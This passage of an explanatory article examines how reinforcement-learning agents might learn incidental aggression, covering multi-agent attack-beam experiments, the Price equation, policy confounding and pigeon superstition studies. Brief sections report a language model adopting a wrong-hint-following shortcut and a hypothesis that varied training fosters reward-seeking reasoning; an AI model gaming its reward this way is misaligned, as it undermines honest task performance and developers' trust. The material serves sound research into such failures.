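The penalty for attacking has much more effect on an agent that also explores, because it can find out that refraining is better. Even then, a constant learning rate leaves the estimates noisy. If the agent learned from full returns at a rate of 0.1, each estimate would typically be off by about 0.08, more than the 0.05 difference it has to detect. The agent would prefer refraining more often than not, but it would have periods of attacking until the learning rate fell.

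### How mistaken value spreads

So far each action in each state has had its own value in a table. Most interesting environments have far too many states for that, so the learner uses a function, often a neural network, that computes values from features of the state. What it learns in one state then changes its estimates in others.

This can produce an error that more data will not remove. Suppose the agent meets rivals and bystanders equally often and attacks both at the same rate. Attacking a rival raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and attacking a bystander does nothing. If the learner has just one number for the effect of attacking, the best fit is 20 points. It will underrate attacks on rivals and give attacks on bystanders credit that attacks on rivals earned. A network that can tell the two apart can learn the difference, but it may well treat them alike early in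 training.

Bootstrapping then carries the error to earlier states. If the agent overrates attacking a bystander by 0.2, and attacking looks like its best option at that point, it also overrates the step that leads to the bystander by 0.18 and the step before that by about 0.16. It may therefore learn to seek out bystanders. Corrections spread back the same way, but only after the agent learns that the attack is worth less than it expected.

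Q-learning adds a further bias by taking the maximum over its estimates. When several estimates are noisy, the highest is usually an overestimate. If an agent that approaches a bystander can attack in ten equally useless ways, and each estimate has an independent error of about 0.05, the highest of the ten will be too high by 0.077 on average. Q-learning passes this inflated value back, so approaching the bystander looks better than walking past. *Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by keeping two separate sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value.

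*Deep Q-learning* combines all of these ingredients. It replaces the table with a deep neural network and usually trains on a stored sample of past experience, so it can learn from the same lucky episode many times. Methods that combine function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated can also become unstable. If chance pairings of attacks and rewards easily produced lasting aggression, deep Q-learning agents would be a good place to look for it.

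### Attack beams that paid nothing

In two experiments published in 2017, deep Q-learning agents could attack each other but got no direct reward for it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used a game in which agents collect apples from a shared orchard. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. A bare spot with more than four apples around it has a 10% chance per step of growing a new one, a spot with only one or two has a 1% chance, and a spot with none stays bare until the next episode. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes anyone it hits for 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Neither agent gains or loses reward from the hit, but aiming and firing take time the shooter could have used to collect apples.

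At first the agents moved at random and apples were plentiful. As they learned to collect apples, they tagged each other less, and Perolat and colleagues concluded that the agents could detect no benefit from tagging. After about 900 episodes, the agents collected so well that they stripped the orchard bare. At the worst point they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random. They then began tagging again when apples were very scarce, since removing a rival left more for the tagger, and gradually came to tag when apples were more plentiful too. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because the orchard could regrow while some agents were always in time-out.

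The early decline in tagging is weaker evidence than the later rise. The agents had eight possible actions, so an agent acting entirely at random fires on one step in eight. The researchers reduced the share of random choices from 100% to 10% during training, which alone cut random firing to about one step in eighty. The decline therefore shows only that the agents' deliberate choices produced fewer hits than random play did. Random choices cannot explain the later rise, because their share never went back up.

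In the other experiment, which used the two-player game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that after 40 million steps of training, agents fired more where apples were scarcer or a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it nearly always rose.

In the orchard game, agents stopped tagging when apples were plentiful and started when apples were rare. In Gathering, agents also fired less when apples were plentiful. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if the agents were superstitious. If they credited the beam with whatever apples happened to follow a shot, they should fire most where apples are plentiful, because almost every shot there is soon followed by an apple.

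Scarcity complicates this argument because an agent with no apples in reach loses almost nothing by firing, and might fire more for that reason alone. The length of the time-out is a cleaner test because it changes what a hit achieves without changing how many steps a shot takes. Agents fired more when the time-out was longer.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves, with results that are harder to interpret. Agents with larger networks fired more. The researchers suggest that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, which fits an attack that helps the agent only if it hits. Agents that discounted the future less also fired more, plausibly because the reward for removing a rival comes later, but weaker discounting would also extend the credit for an accidental success further back. Agents with a larger store of past experience fired less. The researchers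 attribute this to better dodging, but a larger store would also average out more luck, so superstition could explain the result equally well.

Two further analyses of the orchard game provide the strongest evidence that tagging was useful. In one, Perolat and colleagues allowed only one of twelve agents to tag. That agent took over part of the map, kept the others out, and collected more apples than they did. Since the researchers chose which agent could tag, the difference cannot be due to better players choosing to tag. In the other, they pitted trained policies that tagged against trained policies that did not. After 3,000 episodes of training, a policy that tagged earned more than one that did not, regardless of how many other players tagged, although the group did best when seven players did not tag.

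These comparisons show that being able to tag, or following a policy that tags, had some value, but not that every shot did. An agent that has learned to defend a territory may also fire at passers-by who don't threaten its apples, and a count of shots would not distinguish these from defensive shots.

The experiments also don't test the main question of lock-in, because a useless shot, like the walk to the corner in the Invest game, lowers the agent's return in a way that an incidental attack doesn't. If an agent next to an apple fires before taking it, every later reward is delayed by one step, which lowers its expected return by 1% at the discount of 0.99 that both studies used. A learner that drops useless shots under these conditions has detected this small loss, and might still keep firing them if they didn't lower its return.

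### Agents that punished a harmless act

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that look much more superstitious. Groups of eight agents collected coloured berries worth 4 points each, and could fire a "punishing beam" at one another. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo, and any agent that ate it looked a different colour to the others. In other populations a second, harmless berry was also taboo, and agents there learned to punish others for eating it.

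Punishing taboo-breakers did earn points, however. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier account of the experiment, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) explain that when one agent fired the beam at another, the shooter lost 20 points and the victim lost 35. If the victim had broken a taboo, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, or almost four berries. If not, the shooter only lost points. The punishers were therefore right to credit the beam for their gain, and the agents that learned to avoid the harmless berry were right to connect it with losing 35 points. The rule itself was arbitrary, and the researchers had built it into the game. A shooter could not see which taboo its victim had broken, because both berries produced the same change of colour.

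These agents also differed from those in the apple games in being *actor-critic* agents, which, like A2C, train an explicit policy with the help of a learned value function. Even so, where punishing brought no benefit, they behaved much as the orchard agents had at first. Every population first learned to stop firing at agents that had broken no taboo. Populations without taboos, in which punishing could never bring a benefit, stopped fastest. This result again concerns an attack that carries a penalty, and a much larger one than a wasted step, since each shot that hit lost the shooter as much reward as five berries gave.

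The clearest failure of credit assignment in this experiment was the opposite error, missing a real cause of harm. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. By the time the poison took effect, an agent had usually eaten many other berries. According to the 2020 account, the researchers trained the networks on 100-step stretches of experience. The poison's delay was just as long, which may have made the connection even harder to learn. A taboo solved the problem by imposing a large penalty much sooner after an agent ate the berry.

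The harmless taboo also helped for a while. In the middle of training, populations with both taboos earned more in total than populations with only the useful one, even though each successful punishment lowered the group's total by 20 points. Köster and colleagues argue that the extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing, which made the useful taboo easier to enforce. To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers placed each one alone in a room with a single object for up to 30 steps, with learning switched off. Agents from the two-taboo populations were quicker to fire at a marked player and slower to approach the poisonous berry. A similar test could also show whether an agent attacks a bystander when it has nothing to gain, which can't be determined by counting attacks during normal play.

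One observation does resemble an attack persisting without a reason. In the 2020 account, Köster and colleagues report that some populations with a single taboo learned to punish accurately but later went back to firing often at agents that had broken no rule. The shooter lost 20 points for each of these hits. No population with two taboos relapsed in this way. The researchers note that such instabilities are common in deep reinforcement learning, but they don't settle on a cause. Shared features may explain the relapse. As agents broke the taboo less often, the networks encountered fewer marked players and may have become worse at distinguishing them from unmarked ones, so that the value learned from punishing marked players spread to unmarked players too.

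## What if aggression accompanies winning without causing it?

An agent that learns from its own games is partly protected from mistaking something that merely accompanies winning for a cause of it. It chooses each action at random, with probabilities set by its policy. Within one situation, therefore, only chance separates the encounters in which it attacks from those in which it refrains, much as a coin toss assigns patients to the two arms of a clinical trial.

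The earlier agent's armour made it more likely both to attack and to win, so it won 80% of the episodes with an attack and about 51% of those without. Suppose REINFORCE trains this agent with a policy that can see the armour and has a separate parameter for each situation. With armour, the agent attacks half the time and wins 90% of its contests, so wins after an attack raise the attack rate by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 per episode on average, and wins after refraining lower it by the same amount. Without armour, each effect is 0.027. The increases and decreases cancel in both situations, so the 29-point difference in win rates has no effect on the average update. If the policy could not detect the armour, it could not attack more often when wearing it, and the correlation would not arise.

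This protection fails when the random draw determines more than whether the agent attacks, when learning in one situation changes behaviour in another, when somebody else chose the actions, or when the agent's later moves depend on whether it attacked.

### Attacking and playing well as one plan

Suppose an agent samples a complete plan at the start of each episode, which determines whether it attacks the bystander and whether it then makes good or bad moves in the contest. Good moves win 80% of the time and bad moves 20%, whether or not the agent attacks. The agent initially tends to combine attacks with good moves, perhaps because it first learned by copying skilled players who were also aggressive. It plays many episodes, discards the losses, learns to imitate the wins exactly, and then repeats the process.

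| Plan | Share at first | Chance of winning | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, good moves | 30% | 80% | 48% | 56% |
| Refrain, good moves | 20% | 80% | 32% | 38% |
| Attack, bad moves | 10% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Refrain, bad moves | 40% | 20% | 16% | 5% |

The agent attacks in 40% of its episodes at first, 52% after one round and about 58% after two. The rate then levels off at 60%, because by that point every plan has good moves and 60% of the original good plans included an attack. If most of the good plans had been peaceful, the same procedure would have made the agent more peaceful.

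The result is correct for the plans as a whole, since attacking and then playing well is better than the agent's average plan, but it is a mistake to read it as credit for the attack. At the start, the agent wins 65% of the episodes in which it attacks and 40% of those in which it doesn't. But if an experimenter switched attacks on or off without changing the moves, the agent would win 50% of the time either way.

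If the agent started choosing the attack and the moves independently after the first round, its attack rate would stop rising but remain at 52% of episodes, because attacks would then be equally common among wins and losses. The ordinary policy gradient with one parameter per plan could push the rate past 60%, because it also favours the more common of two equally good plans.

### The Price equation

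The American population geneticist George Price published a formula in 1970 that accounts exactly for a change like the one from 40% to 52%. Soubki and colleagues rederive it for reinforcement learning. Let P(i) be the share of episodes that follow plan i before an update and P′(i) the share afterwards. Their ratio is the plan's weight:

ω(i) = P′(i) / P(i)

Let s(i) measure how much of some trait plan i shows, here 1 for an attack and 0 for none, and let Δs(i) be any change in that score during the update. The average trait level after the update is the sum of P′(i) × (s(i) + Δs(i)), and replacing P′(i) with P(i) × ω(i) turns this into an average over the old shares. Subtracting the old trait level gives

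change in trait = average(ω × s) − average(s) + average(ω × Δs)

The new shares add up to 1, so the average of ω over the old shares is 1. The first two terms are therefore the covariance of ω and s, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The result is

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average(ω × Δs)

Biologists call the covariance *selection* and the remaining term *transmission*. In the example, the agent wins half its episodes at first, so plans with good moves have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and plans with bad moves have a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average of ω × s is 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52. Subtracting the starting rate of 0.4 gives a selection term of 0.12, which accounts for the entire change in the first step. Transmission is zero because the contents of each plan don't change.

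Transmission would matter if the plans themselves changed. Suppose a side effect of training meant that, after the update, one in ten of the agent's peaceful good plans included an attack. That would add 0.2 × 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.032, for a total change of 0.152. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, similarly splits each update into a part that reweights designs the policy already produces and a part that moves the policy towards new ones.

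The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the reason for the covariance. If attacking really did raise an agent's chance of winning from 40% to 65%, its attack rate would also rise from 40% to 52% in one round. The two agents would start to differ in the next round, when the one with useful attacks would reach about 64%, compared with 58% for the one whose attacks merely accompany good moves. The agent with useful attacks would then continue towards 100%.

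This difference also matters for forecasts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning and its *selective advantage* to predict how it will spread. The selective advantage is the gap between the behaviour's average reward and that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of attempts. In the example, the attack's selective advantage starts at 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, shrinks as good moves become common, and disappears once all plans have them. A forecast that kept the advantage at 0.5 would predict that the agent eventually attacks everyone.

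### Traits that hitchhike in language models

Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation in a simulation and in two small language models. The simulation, which is close to the table of plans above, had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward. Each action also either had or lacked a trait that was not part of the reward, and the researchers chose how strongly this trait correlated with quality. They ran 2,000 updates of GRPO, with five random seeds for each setting. The trait spread when it correlated positively with quality, declined when it correlated negatively, and could not spread when no action had it.

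This shows that a trait with no effect on reward can spread through correlation alone. The researchers also report that the Price equation tracked the trait's course, but this was almost guaranteed because the table was finite and the trait was fixed.

In the first language-model experiment, the researchers gave a model with half a billion parameters multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint supposedly from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained separate models with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control group without hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. To measure how far a model followed hints, they asked it 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked how much more often it chose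 a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

In five of the nine runs where hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. Hints were right 50% of the time in one of those five runs, 75% in two and 90% in two. In the other conditions, the effect of hints ended near zero. Models trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint was present, so they were able to learn the arithmetic.

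Hint-following probably helped the model earn the reward, at least early on, although Soubki and colleagues treat it as a hitchhiker because the reward did not target it. With four options, as in their sample question, a guess is right 25% of the time. Following hints that are right half the time therefore beats guessing by 25 percentage points, while following hints that are right 25% of the time gains nothing. The habit appeared at roughly that break-even point. The experiment is therefore closer to a case where attacking helps a weak player than to one where the attack is incidental. The run in which hints were right 50% of the time is more worrying. A model that follows every hint there gets only about half its training questions right, so it had apparently settled on a shortcut much worse than doing the sum.

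In the last experiment, the researchers trained a model with two billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and tracked 15 of its 32,768 features over 20 updates. Before training, five of these were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. Training changed only the layers above the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and transmission was zero.

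Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active, mostly within the first three to five updates. The control features stayed near their starting levels overall. This result does not follow from the Price equation, which links a change to the covariance during that same update, because a correlation measured beforehand may not last. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 over three runs, which shows that researchers can estimate the covariance from samples. However, nobody switched the features on or off, so some of them may have helped produce the correct answers.

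Soubki and colleagues mention a well-known parallel from animal breeding. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Lower aggression was the target in that case, and the physical changes accompanied it. For an unwanted trait in a language model, the researchers suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward, but they did not test this.

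### Which training pressures make a trait spread

A developer can know that a trait covaries with reweighting and still not know what to change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help developers find the pressure that produces an unwanted trait and act on it directly. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

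One candidate pressure is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking reasoning, meaning reasoning about how to get a high reward, more likely to emerge. In the toy model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate at the end. If initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't.

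Incidental aggression may behave differently, because its link with good play can change from game to game. Suppose the example had a second game, where attacks go with bad moves as strongly as they went with good moves in the first: 10% of plans attack and play well, 40% refrain and play well, 30% attack and play badly, and 20% refrain and play badly. The agent again attacks 40% of the time, but keeping only the wins lowers the rate to 28%, a change of −0.12. If the agent plays both games equally often, its average attack rate does not change. Varied training should therefore reduce the reinforcement of incidental aggression when aggression happens to accompany skilled play in only one game, but do little when the two go together in every game.

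### When attacks on rivals spread to bystanders

Sharing parameters across situations can do more harm in a policy than in the value function described earlier, which gave attacks on bystanders part of the credit for attacks on rivals. Suppose one policy parameter controls both kinds of attack. Encounters with rivals raise it, because attacking rivals helps the agent win, and encounters with bystanders don't change it on average. The parameter therefore keeps rising until the agent attacks everyone, whereas the value function settles on an estimate between the values of the two kinds of attack.

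Giving the agent some ability to tell rivals from bystanders helps less than one might expect. Suppose the log-odds of an attack are the sum of a shared parameter and one specific to rivals or to bystanders, and the agent starts by attacking each group 20% of the time. Training then raises its attack rate on rivals to 99%. The shared and rival parameters receive identical updates, so each accounts for half of the rise in log-odds. The bystander parameter doesn't change, but the increase in the shared parameter raises the attack rate on bystanders from 20% to about 83%.

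Further training does not undo this, because the agent wins equally often whether it attacks bystanders or leaves them alone. Even a small penalty for attacking them would help where more data would not, because the bystander parameter would then affect the reward.

### Learning from other people's wins

The random draw protects an agent from wrongly crediting aggression only if the agent made the draw itself. A learner might instead study a record of other people's games. If those players knew whether they had armour and attacked more often when they did, but the record leaves the armour out, the learner could be misled. It might see that players won 80% of the time when they attacked and 51% when they didn't, and conclude that it should always attack. It would then win 60% of its contests, the same as if it never attacked.

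The learner can correct this by playing its own games. It cannot observe its armour either, so it attacks equally often with and without armour, and its win rates after attacking and after refraining are the same. But it must sometimes refrain to compare them, and a learner that chooses actions based on the record will rarely do so.

Some methods train only on wins, or take a desired win as an input when choosing actions. A *Decision Transformer* trains on recorded games to predict the next action from the current state and the return the player went on to collect. To play, it is given a high target return and takes the action it predicts would accompany that return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this method doesn't distinguish returns earned through skill from those due to luck.

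In their simplest example, a player chooses between two gambles and a safe option that always pays 1. In the recorded games, players chose each option a third of the time. One of the gambles also pays 1 about half the time, but its average result over all plays is a loss of 2.5. Among the games that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe option and one-third used this gamble. A model that imitates those games therefore gambles a third of the time and earns an average of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17. More data does not help, because the games it imitates never include those in which the gamble lost.

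The size of this error depends on whether attacking lowers the attacker's chance of winning. If the recorded players attacked in 20% of games and the attacks made no difference, then 20% of the wins contain an attack, and an agent that imitates the wins will also attack in 20% of games. If attacking lowered the chance of winning from 60% to 50%, about 17% of the wins still contain an attack. The agent would attack almost as often as the recorded players did, because its training data leaves out the games that attackers lost. It would need about 18 rounds of collecting new games and imitating its wins to bring the rate below 1%.

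Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts the recorded games into clusters and uses a cluster's average return as the target instead of a single game's return. It is hard to sort games by what the player did without also sorting them by luck. ESPER therefore trains a second network to predict each next state with the help of the cluster label, and adjusts the labels so that they don't improve its predictions. Another part of the training keeps the labels informative about the player's actions, since otherwise every game would end up in one cluster.

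ESPER outscored a Decision Transformer on three tasks with random elements: 1.0 versus −0.02 in the gambling game, 0.99 versus 0.80 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 0.81 versus 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average score on each task is 1, and each figure is a method's best performance averaged over three runs. A standard method that learns values also solved the gambling game but scored lower than ESPER on the other two tasks.

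Averaging away the luck would expose the harmful attack, whose cluster wins only 50% of its games, but it would not stop a learner from copying the harmless one. In the table of plans, both plans with good moves win 80% of the time, so a learner targeting 80% would copy them in their original proportions and attack in 60% of its games. Averaging also would not fix the missing armour, because the cluster of attacking games really did win 80%.

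### When later moves depend on the attack

In a variant of the plans example, the agent decides about the bystander first and chooses its moves afterwards, and it has learned to play well in 75% of the episodes in which it attacked but only 33% of those in which it refrained. All the frequencies are the same as in the original example. If an experimenter forces an attack and then lets the agent choose its moves, the agent wins 65% of the time. If the experimenter blocks the attack, it wins 40% of the time. The attack still has no direct effect on the contest, but it has become a cue for the agent to play better. A policy-gradient method will strengthen the attack because attacking raises this agent's chance of winning.

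Such a dependence can develop during training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes *policy confounding*, in which an agent's own policy creates a correlation that the agent then comes to rely on. In the paper's main example, an agent at the start of a maze sees a green or purple signal and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it no longer needs to, because it can choose each move from its position in the maze.

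The researchers then tested trained agents in a maze with a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, often went to the wrong goal. Their scores in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once the agents had committed to their usual paths.

Suau and colleagues compare two predictions of reward, both based on the information that an agent uses. One is the reward when the agent reaches a situation by following its own policy, and the other is the reward when an experimenter puts it there. If the two differ, the policy has confounded the information. For example, an agent that walks to the green goal by itself always earns 1, because it only goes there after a green signal. If an experimenter places it there, it earns or loses 1, depending on the signal.

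An attack could serve the same purpose as the path by recording which signal the agent saw. Suppose a bystander stands at the start of the maze, and the agent attacks after a green signal but not after a purple one. Later, it heads for the green goal if the bystander is on the floor and otherwise for the purple one. It always reaches the right goal. Blocking the attack after a green signal sends it to the wrong goal, and so does forcing an attack after a purple signal. During training, any random departure from the habit would end badly and so strengthen the habit. Averaged over both signals, the agent succeeds half the time whether the attack is forced or blocked, so the contingency appears to be zero even though the attack affects the outcome of every game. An experimenter would have to compare the results for each signal separately. Suau and colleagues did not study attacks, but their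 explanation does not require the action to be harmless.

Their experiments also show when the problem is worst. Deep Q-learning agents kept choosing correctly on the ice when they trained on their last 100,000 experiences, which included many from older policies. With only the last 10,000, they too began to fail. Continuing to take 10% of actions at random fixed this. PPO agents stopped failing when the researchers replaced 20% of their actions with random ones. In another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door, random actions did not always prevent the failure.

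So learning only from the current policy was a weakness here, although it protected the agent with armour. A policy's random draws work as an experiment only while its choices still vary, and they vary less as the agent trains. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, contrasts policy confounding with the confounding in imitation learning, where the learner does not help create the misleading correlation.

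### Forcing, blocking and faking attacks

An experimenter can test directly whether a trained agent's attacks help it win by switching off learning, forcing an attack in a random half of the encounters, blocking it in the other half and comparing the win rates. If the true win rate is around 60%, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points four times out of five takes about 1,500 encounters in each half, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 9,600.

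If forced attacks do raise the win rate, the experimenter should repeat the test with the agent's later moves held fixed, for instance by replaying those from a matching episode. If the advantage remains, it comes from the attack's effect on the contest, such as removing a competitor. Otherwise, it came from how the agent plays after attacking. Holding the moves fixed is easy in a short game, but in a long one the replayed moves may soon stop making sense.

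Finding out why an agent became aggressive in the first place requires a different test, in which the experimenter intervenes during training. In the plans example, the experimenter could replace every decision about the bystander with an independent draw that calls for an attack 40% of the time. Attacks would then occur in 40% of the wins, and imitating the wins would leave the attack rate at 40% instead of raising it to 52%. The 12-point difference is the part of the rise that came from attacks being paired with good moves. Psychologists break the link between an action and its reward in a related way, called contingency degradation.

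The forced choices can themselves train the agent to attack if the learning rule treats them as the agent's own. Suppose a REINFORCE agent without a baseline would attack 20% of the time, but the experimenter forces it to attack in half of its encounters and refrain in the rest. The score is 0.8 for an attack and −0.2 for refraining, so it averages 0.3 instead of the zero it would average if the agent chose for itself. With a 60% win rate, each episode pushes the attack parameter up by 0.18 on average (before multiplying by the learning rate), even though attacking has no effect on winning. The experimenter can avoid this by leaving the forced choice out of the update, or by weighting it by the agent's own probability of making that choice divided by the experimenter's.

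Adding a fake attack would test the learning rule more cleanly. The agent gets an extra action that looks like an attack to its network but affects nobody and takes no time, so it cannot lower the return as a wasted shot does. A second useless action, such as a wave, serves as a comparison. The experimenter trains a few hundred agents from different random seeds and looks at the spread in how often they end up using each action. If only chance is at work, some agents should end up using the fake attack constantly and others hardly ever, and the same should be true of the wave. If the fake attack becomes more common than the wave in most runs, the agents are probably carrying over something they learned from real attacks, and removing real attacks from the game should eliminate the difference.

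Among the experiments with attacks described so far, Perolat and colleagues' orchard game comes closest to controlling who attacks and when. They let only one agent tag, but that agent still decided when to fire. Suau and colleagues randomly replaced actions taken by their PPO agents. An experimenter could control the timing of attacks by applying that method to the attack action alone and recording which attacks were forced.

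## Do animals learn rituals and attacks from accidental rewards?

In the apple games, a useless shot wasted time, and an agent's play affected how many apples it got. A clock that delivers food at fixed times makes the test simpler, because nothing the animal does brings the food sooner or keeps it away. Every action therefore has a contingency of zero. Skinner used such a clock in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), with eight pigeons kept at 75% of their well-fed weight. For a few minutes each day, a food hopper swung into the cage at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and stayed for five seconds.

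Six of the birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, one kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and one tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and another made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements was noticeable before the feedings began.

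In Skinner's explanation, a bird becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when the hopper appears. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food arrives, which strengthens the habit. Longer intervals between feedings should weaken the effect, because the bird repeats the movement many times without food. Skinner found that intervals of 15 seconds worked well and intervals of a minute much less well.

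Skinner followed one bird for longer, feeding it once a minute. Its habit began as a sharp turn of the head and grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. When he stopped the feeding, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit almost disappeared. This decline of a learned behaviour after rewards end is called *extinction*. The hopping returned when feeding resumed. After a second extinction, however, feeding produced a habit of walking about the cage, and the bird never hopped again, as one would expect if chance determined the movement.

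The feedback that Skinner describes also drives a reward-inaction agent towards always or never attacking. But this feedback works only if food strengthens behaviour even when the bird expects it. A learner that subtracted an accurate baseline would stop updating once it had learned that food always came, because the return would equal the baseline. If pigeons learn similarly, accidental rewards could shape their habits only during the first feedings.

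### Birds that settled on the same movements

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but recorded the birds' behaviour in much more detail. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. An observer pressed a button for each type of behaviour, so the researchers could plot how often each occurred in each second after a feeding. Some birds continued for more than 100 daily sessions.

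The behaviour fell into two groups. *Interim activities*, such as turning, flapping and pecking the floor, came soon after food and varied from bird to bird. The *terminal response* began later and continued until the next food arrived. In all four birds it eventually became pecking at the feeder wall, although one bird did so only on the 12-second schedule. Staddon and Simmelhag suspect that Skinner sometimes recorded interim activities, which can be more striking than the terminal response early in training. If so, accidental reward explains them poorly, because they seldom occurred just before food.

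How the pecking began is even harder to explain by accidental reward. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. Pecking then abruptly replaced this behavior, even though it was what the birds were most often doing when food arrived and so, by Skinner's account, should have become their ritual. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session. A policy-gradient agent with a separate parameter for each action could not switch this way, because it directly strengthens only actions it has tried.

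Staddon and Simmelhag point out that food naturally makes pigeons peck, and propose that the birds came to peck when they expected food. When the varying schedule never delivered food between 13 and 21 seconds after the last feeding, two birds pecked slightly less during part of that gap. The researchers do not think this explains every case, because one bird kept its head in the feeder as its terminal response until the schedule changed.

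Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested accidental reward more directly. They fed pigeons every 15 seconds and coded their behaviour every 3 seconds. In the first experiment, all four birds were behaving almost identically within two sessions. They often walked away from the feeder after eating, then returned to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts, but did not peck it.

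To make accidental reward more likely to work, the researchers spent three days using food to train two new birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave food regardless of what the birds did. Each bird was now most likely to be making its trained movement when food came, but that movement declined rapidly as the usual wall behaviour emerged. The observer did not know which bird had learned which movement. In another experiment, four birds received no food for 12 sessions, by the end of which they stood nearly motionless. The same wall behaviour returned when food was given again, unlike in Skinner's hopping bird.

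In a further test, Timberlake and Lucas cancelled the next food delivery if a bird stayed active near the feeder. Food came only when the bird was somewhere else, so accidental reward should have favoured other movements from the start. All four birds still developed the wall behaviour at first. One continued it, one soon began standing still to the side, and the other two mainly switched to circling and bobbing towards the middle of the chamber. Consequences changed what most of the birds did, but these birds moved between a few familiar patterns instead of inventing new ones.

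Timberlake and Lucas conclude that frequent food sets off parts of a pigeon's natural search for food, and that the surroundings determine which parts. When they put the feeder in the middle of a large chamber's floor, the birds circled it much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. The effect of surroundings also helps explain why they saw no pecking, although Staddon and Simmelhag did. Differences in the strain of pigeon and the length of training may also have contributed.

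Skinner was not persuaded, and in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* he reports repeating the demonstration many times, often in lectures, and getting a "ritual of unpredictable topography", meaning a movement whose form nobody could foresee. But Steele (2019) notes in an encyclopedia entry on the experiment that many details of the original method are missing. Two of Skinner's six rituals were the same pendulum movement, and Timberlake and Lucas saw most of his other movements as parts of the common pattern. The later experiments are small too, but they recorded behaviour systematically and manipulated what came before food. Their results make accidental reward an unlikely explanation for the form of most of these rituals, though it may still have affected how often a bird used one natural movement instead of another.

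### Can food strengthen what came long before it?

The best-studied interim activity is drinking. Hungry rats fed small amounts at intervals drink far more water than they need, mostly soon after eating. Because this drinking comes so long before the next food, researchers first classed it separately as *adjunctive* behaviour, a by-product of the feeding schedule. In *Adjunctive behaviors are operants* (2013), Peter Killeen and Ricardo Pellón argued instead that it is an *operant*, a behaviour controlled by its consequences. In their view, food strengthens everything an animal does before it, but less as the delay grows.

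López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, set out the case that food reinforces drinking. The assumed effect of food decays exponentially with delay, as credit does under an eligibility trace. Drinking responds to the amount and frequency of food, and rats drink less when licking delays their next meal. They also acquire the drinking habit about as quickly as they learn an ordinary action for a delayed reward. Rick et al. (2018) describe how competition between behaviours could explain when rats drink. Each behaviour gains from its closeness to food, but different behaviours dominate at different delays, so others may displace drinking just before a meal.

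In one experiment, rats received a food pellet every two minutes. One group could drink water only during the first 30 seconds of each interval, and the other only during the last 30. Both groups drank heavily, though the second drank less, probably because checking the feeder competed with drinking. When the researchers swapped the periods, the rats drank at the new times. Excessive drinking is therefore not limited to the period just after a pellet, when food is least likely.

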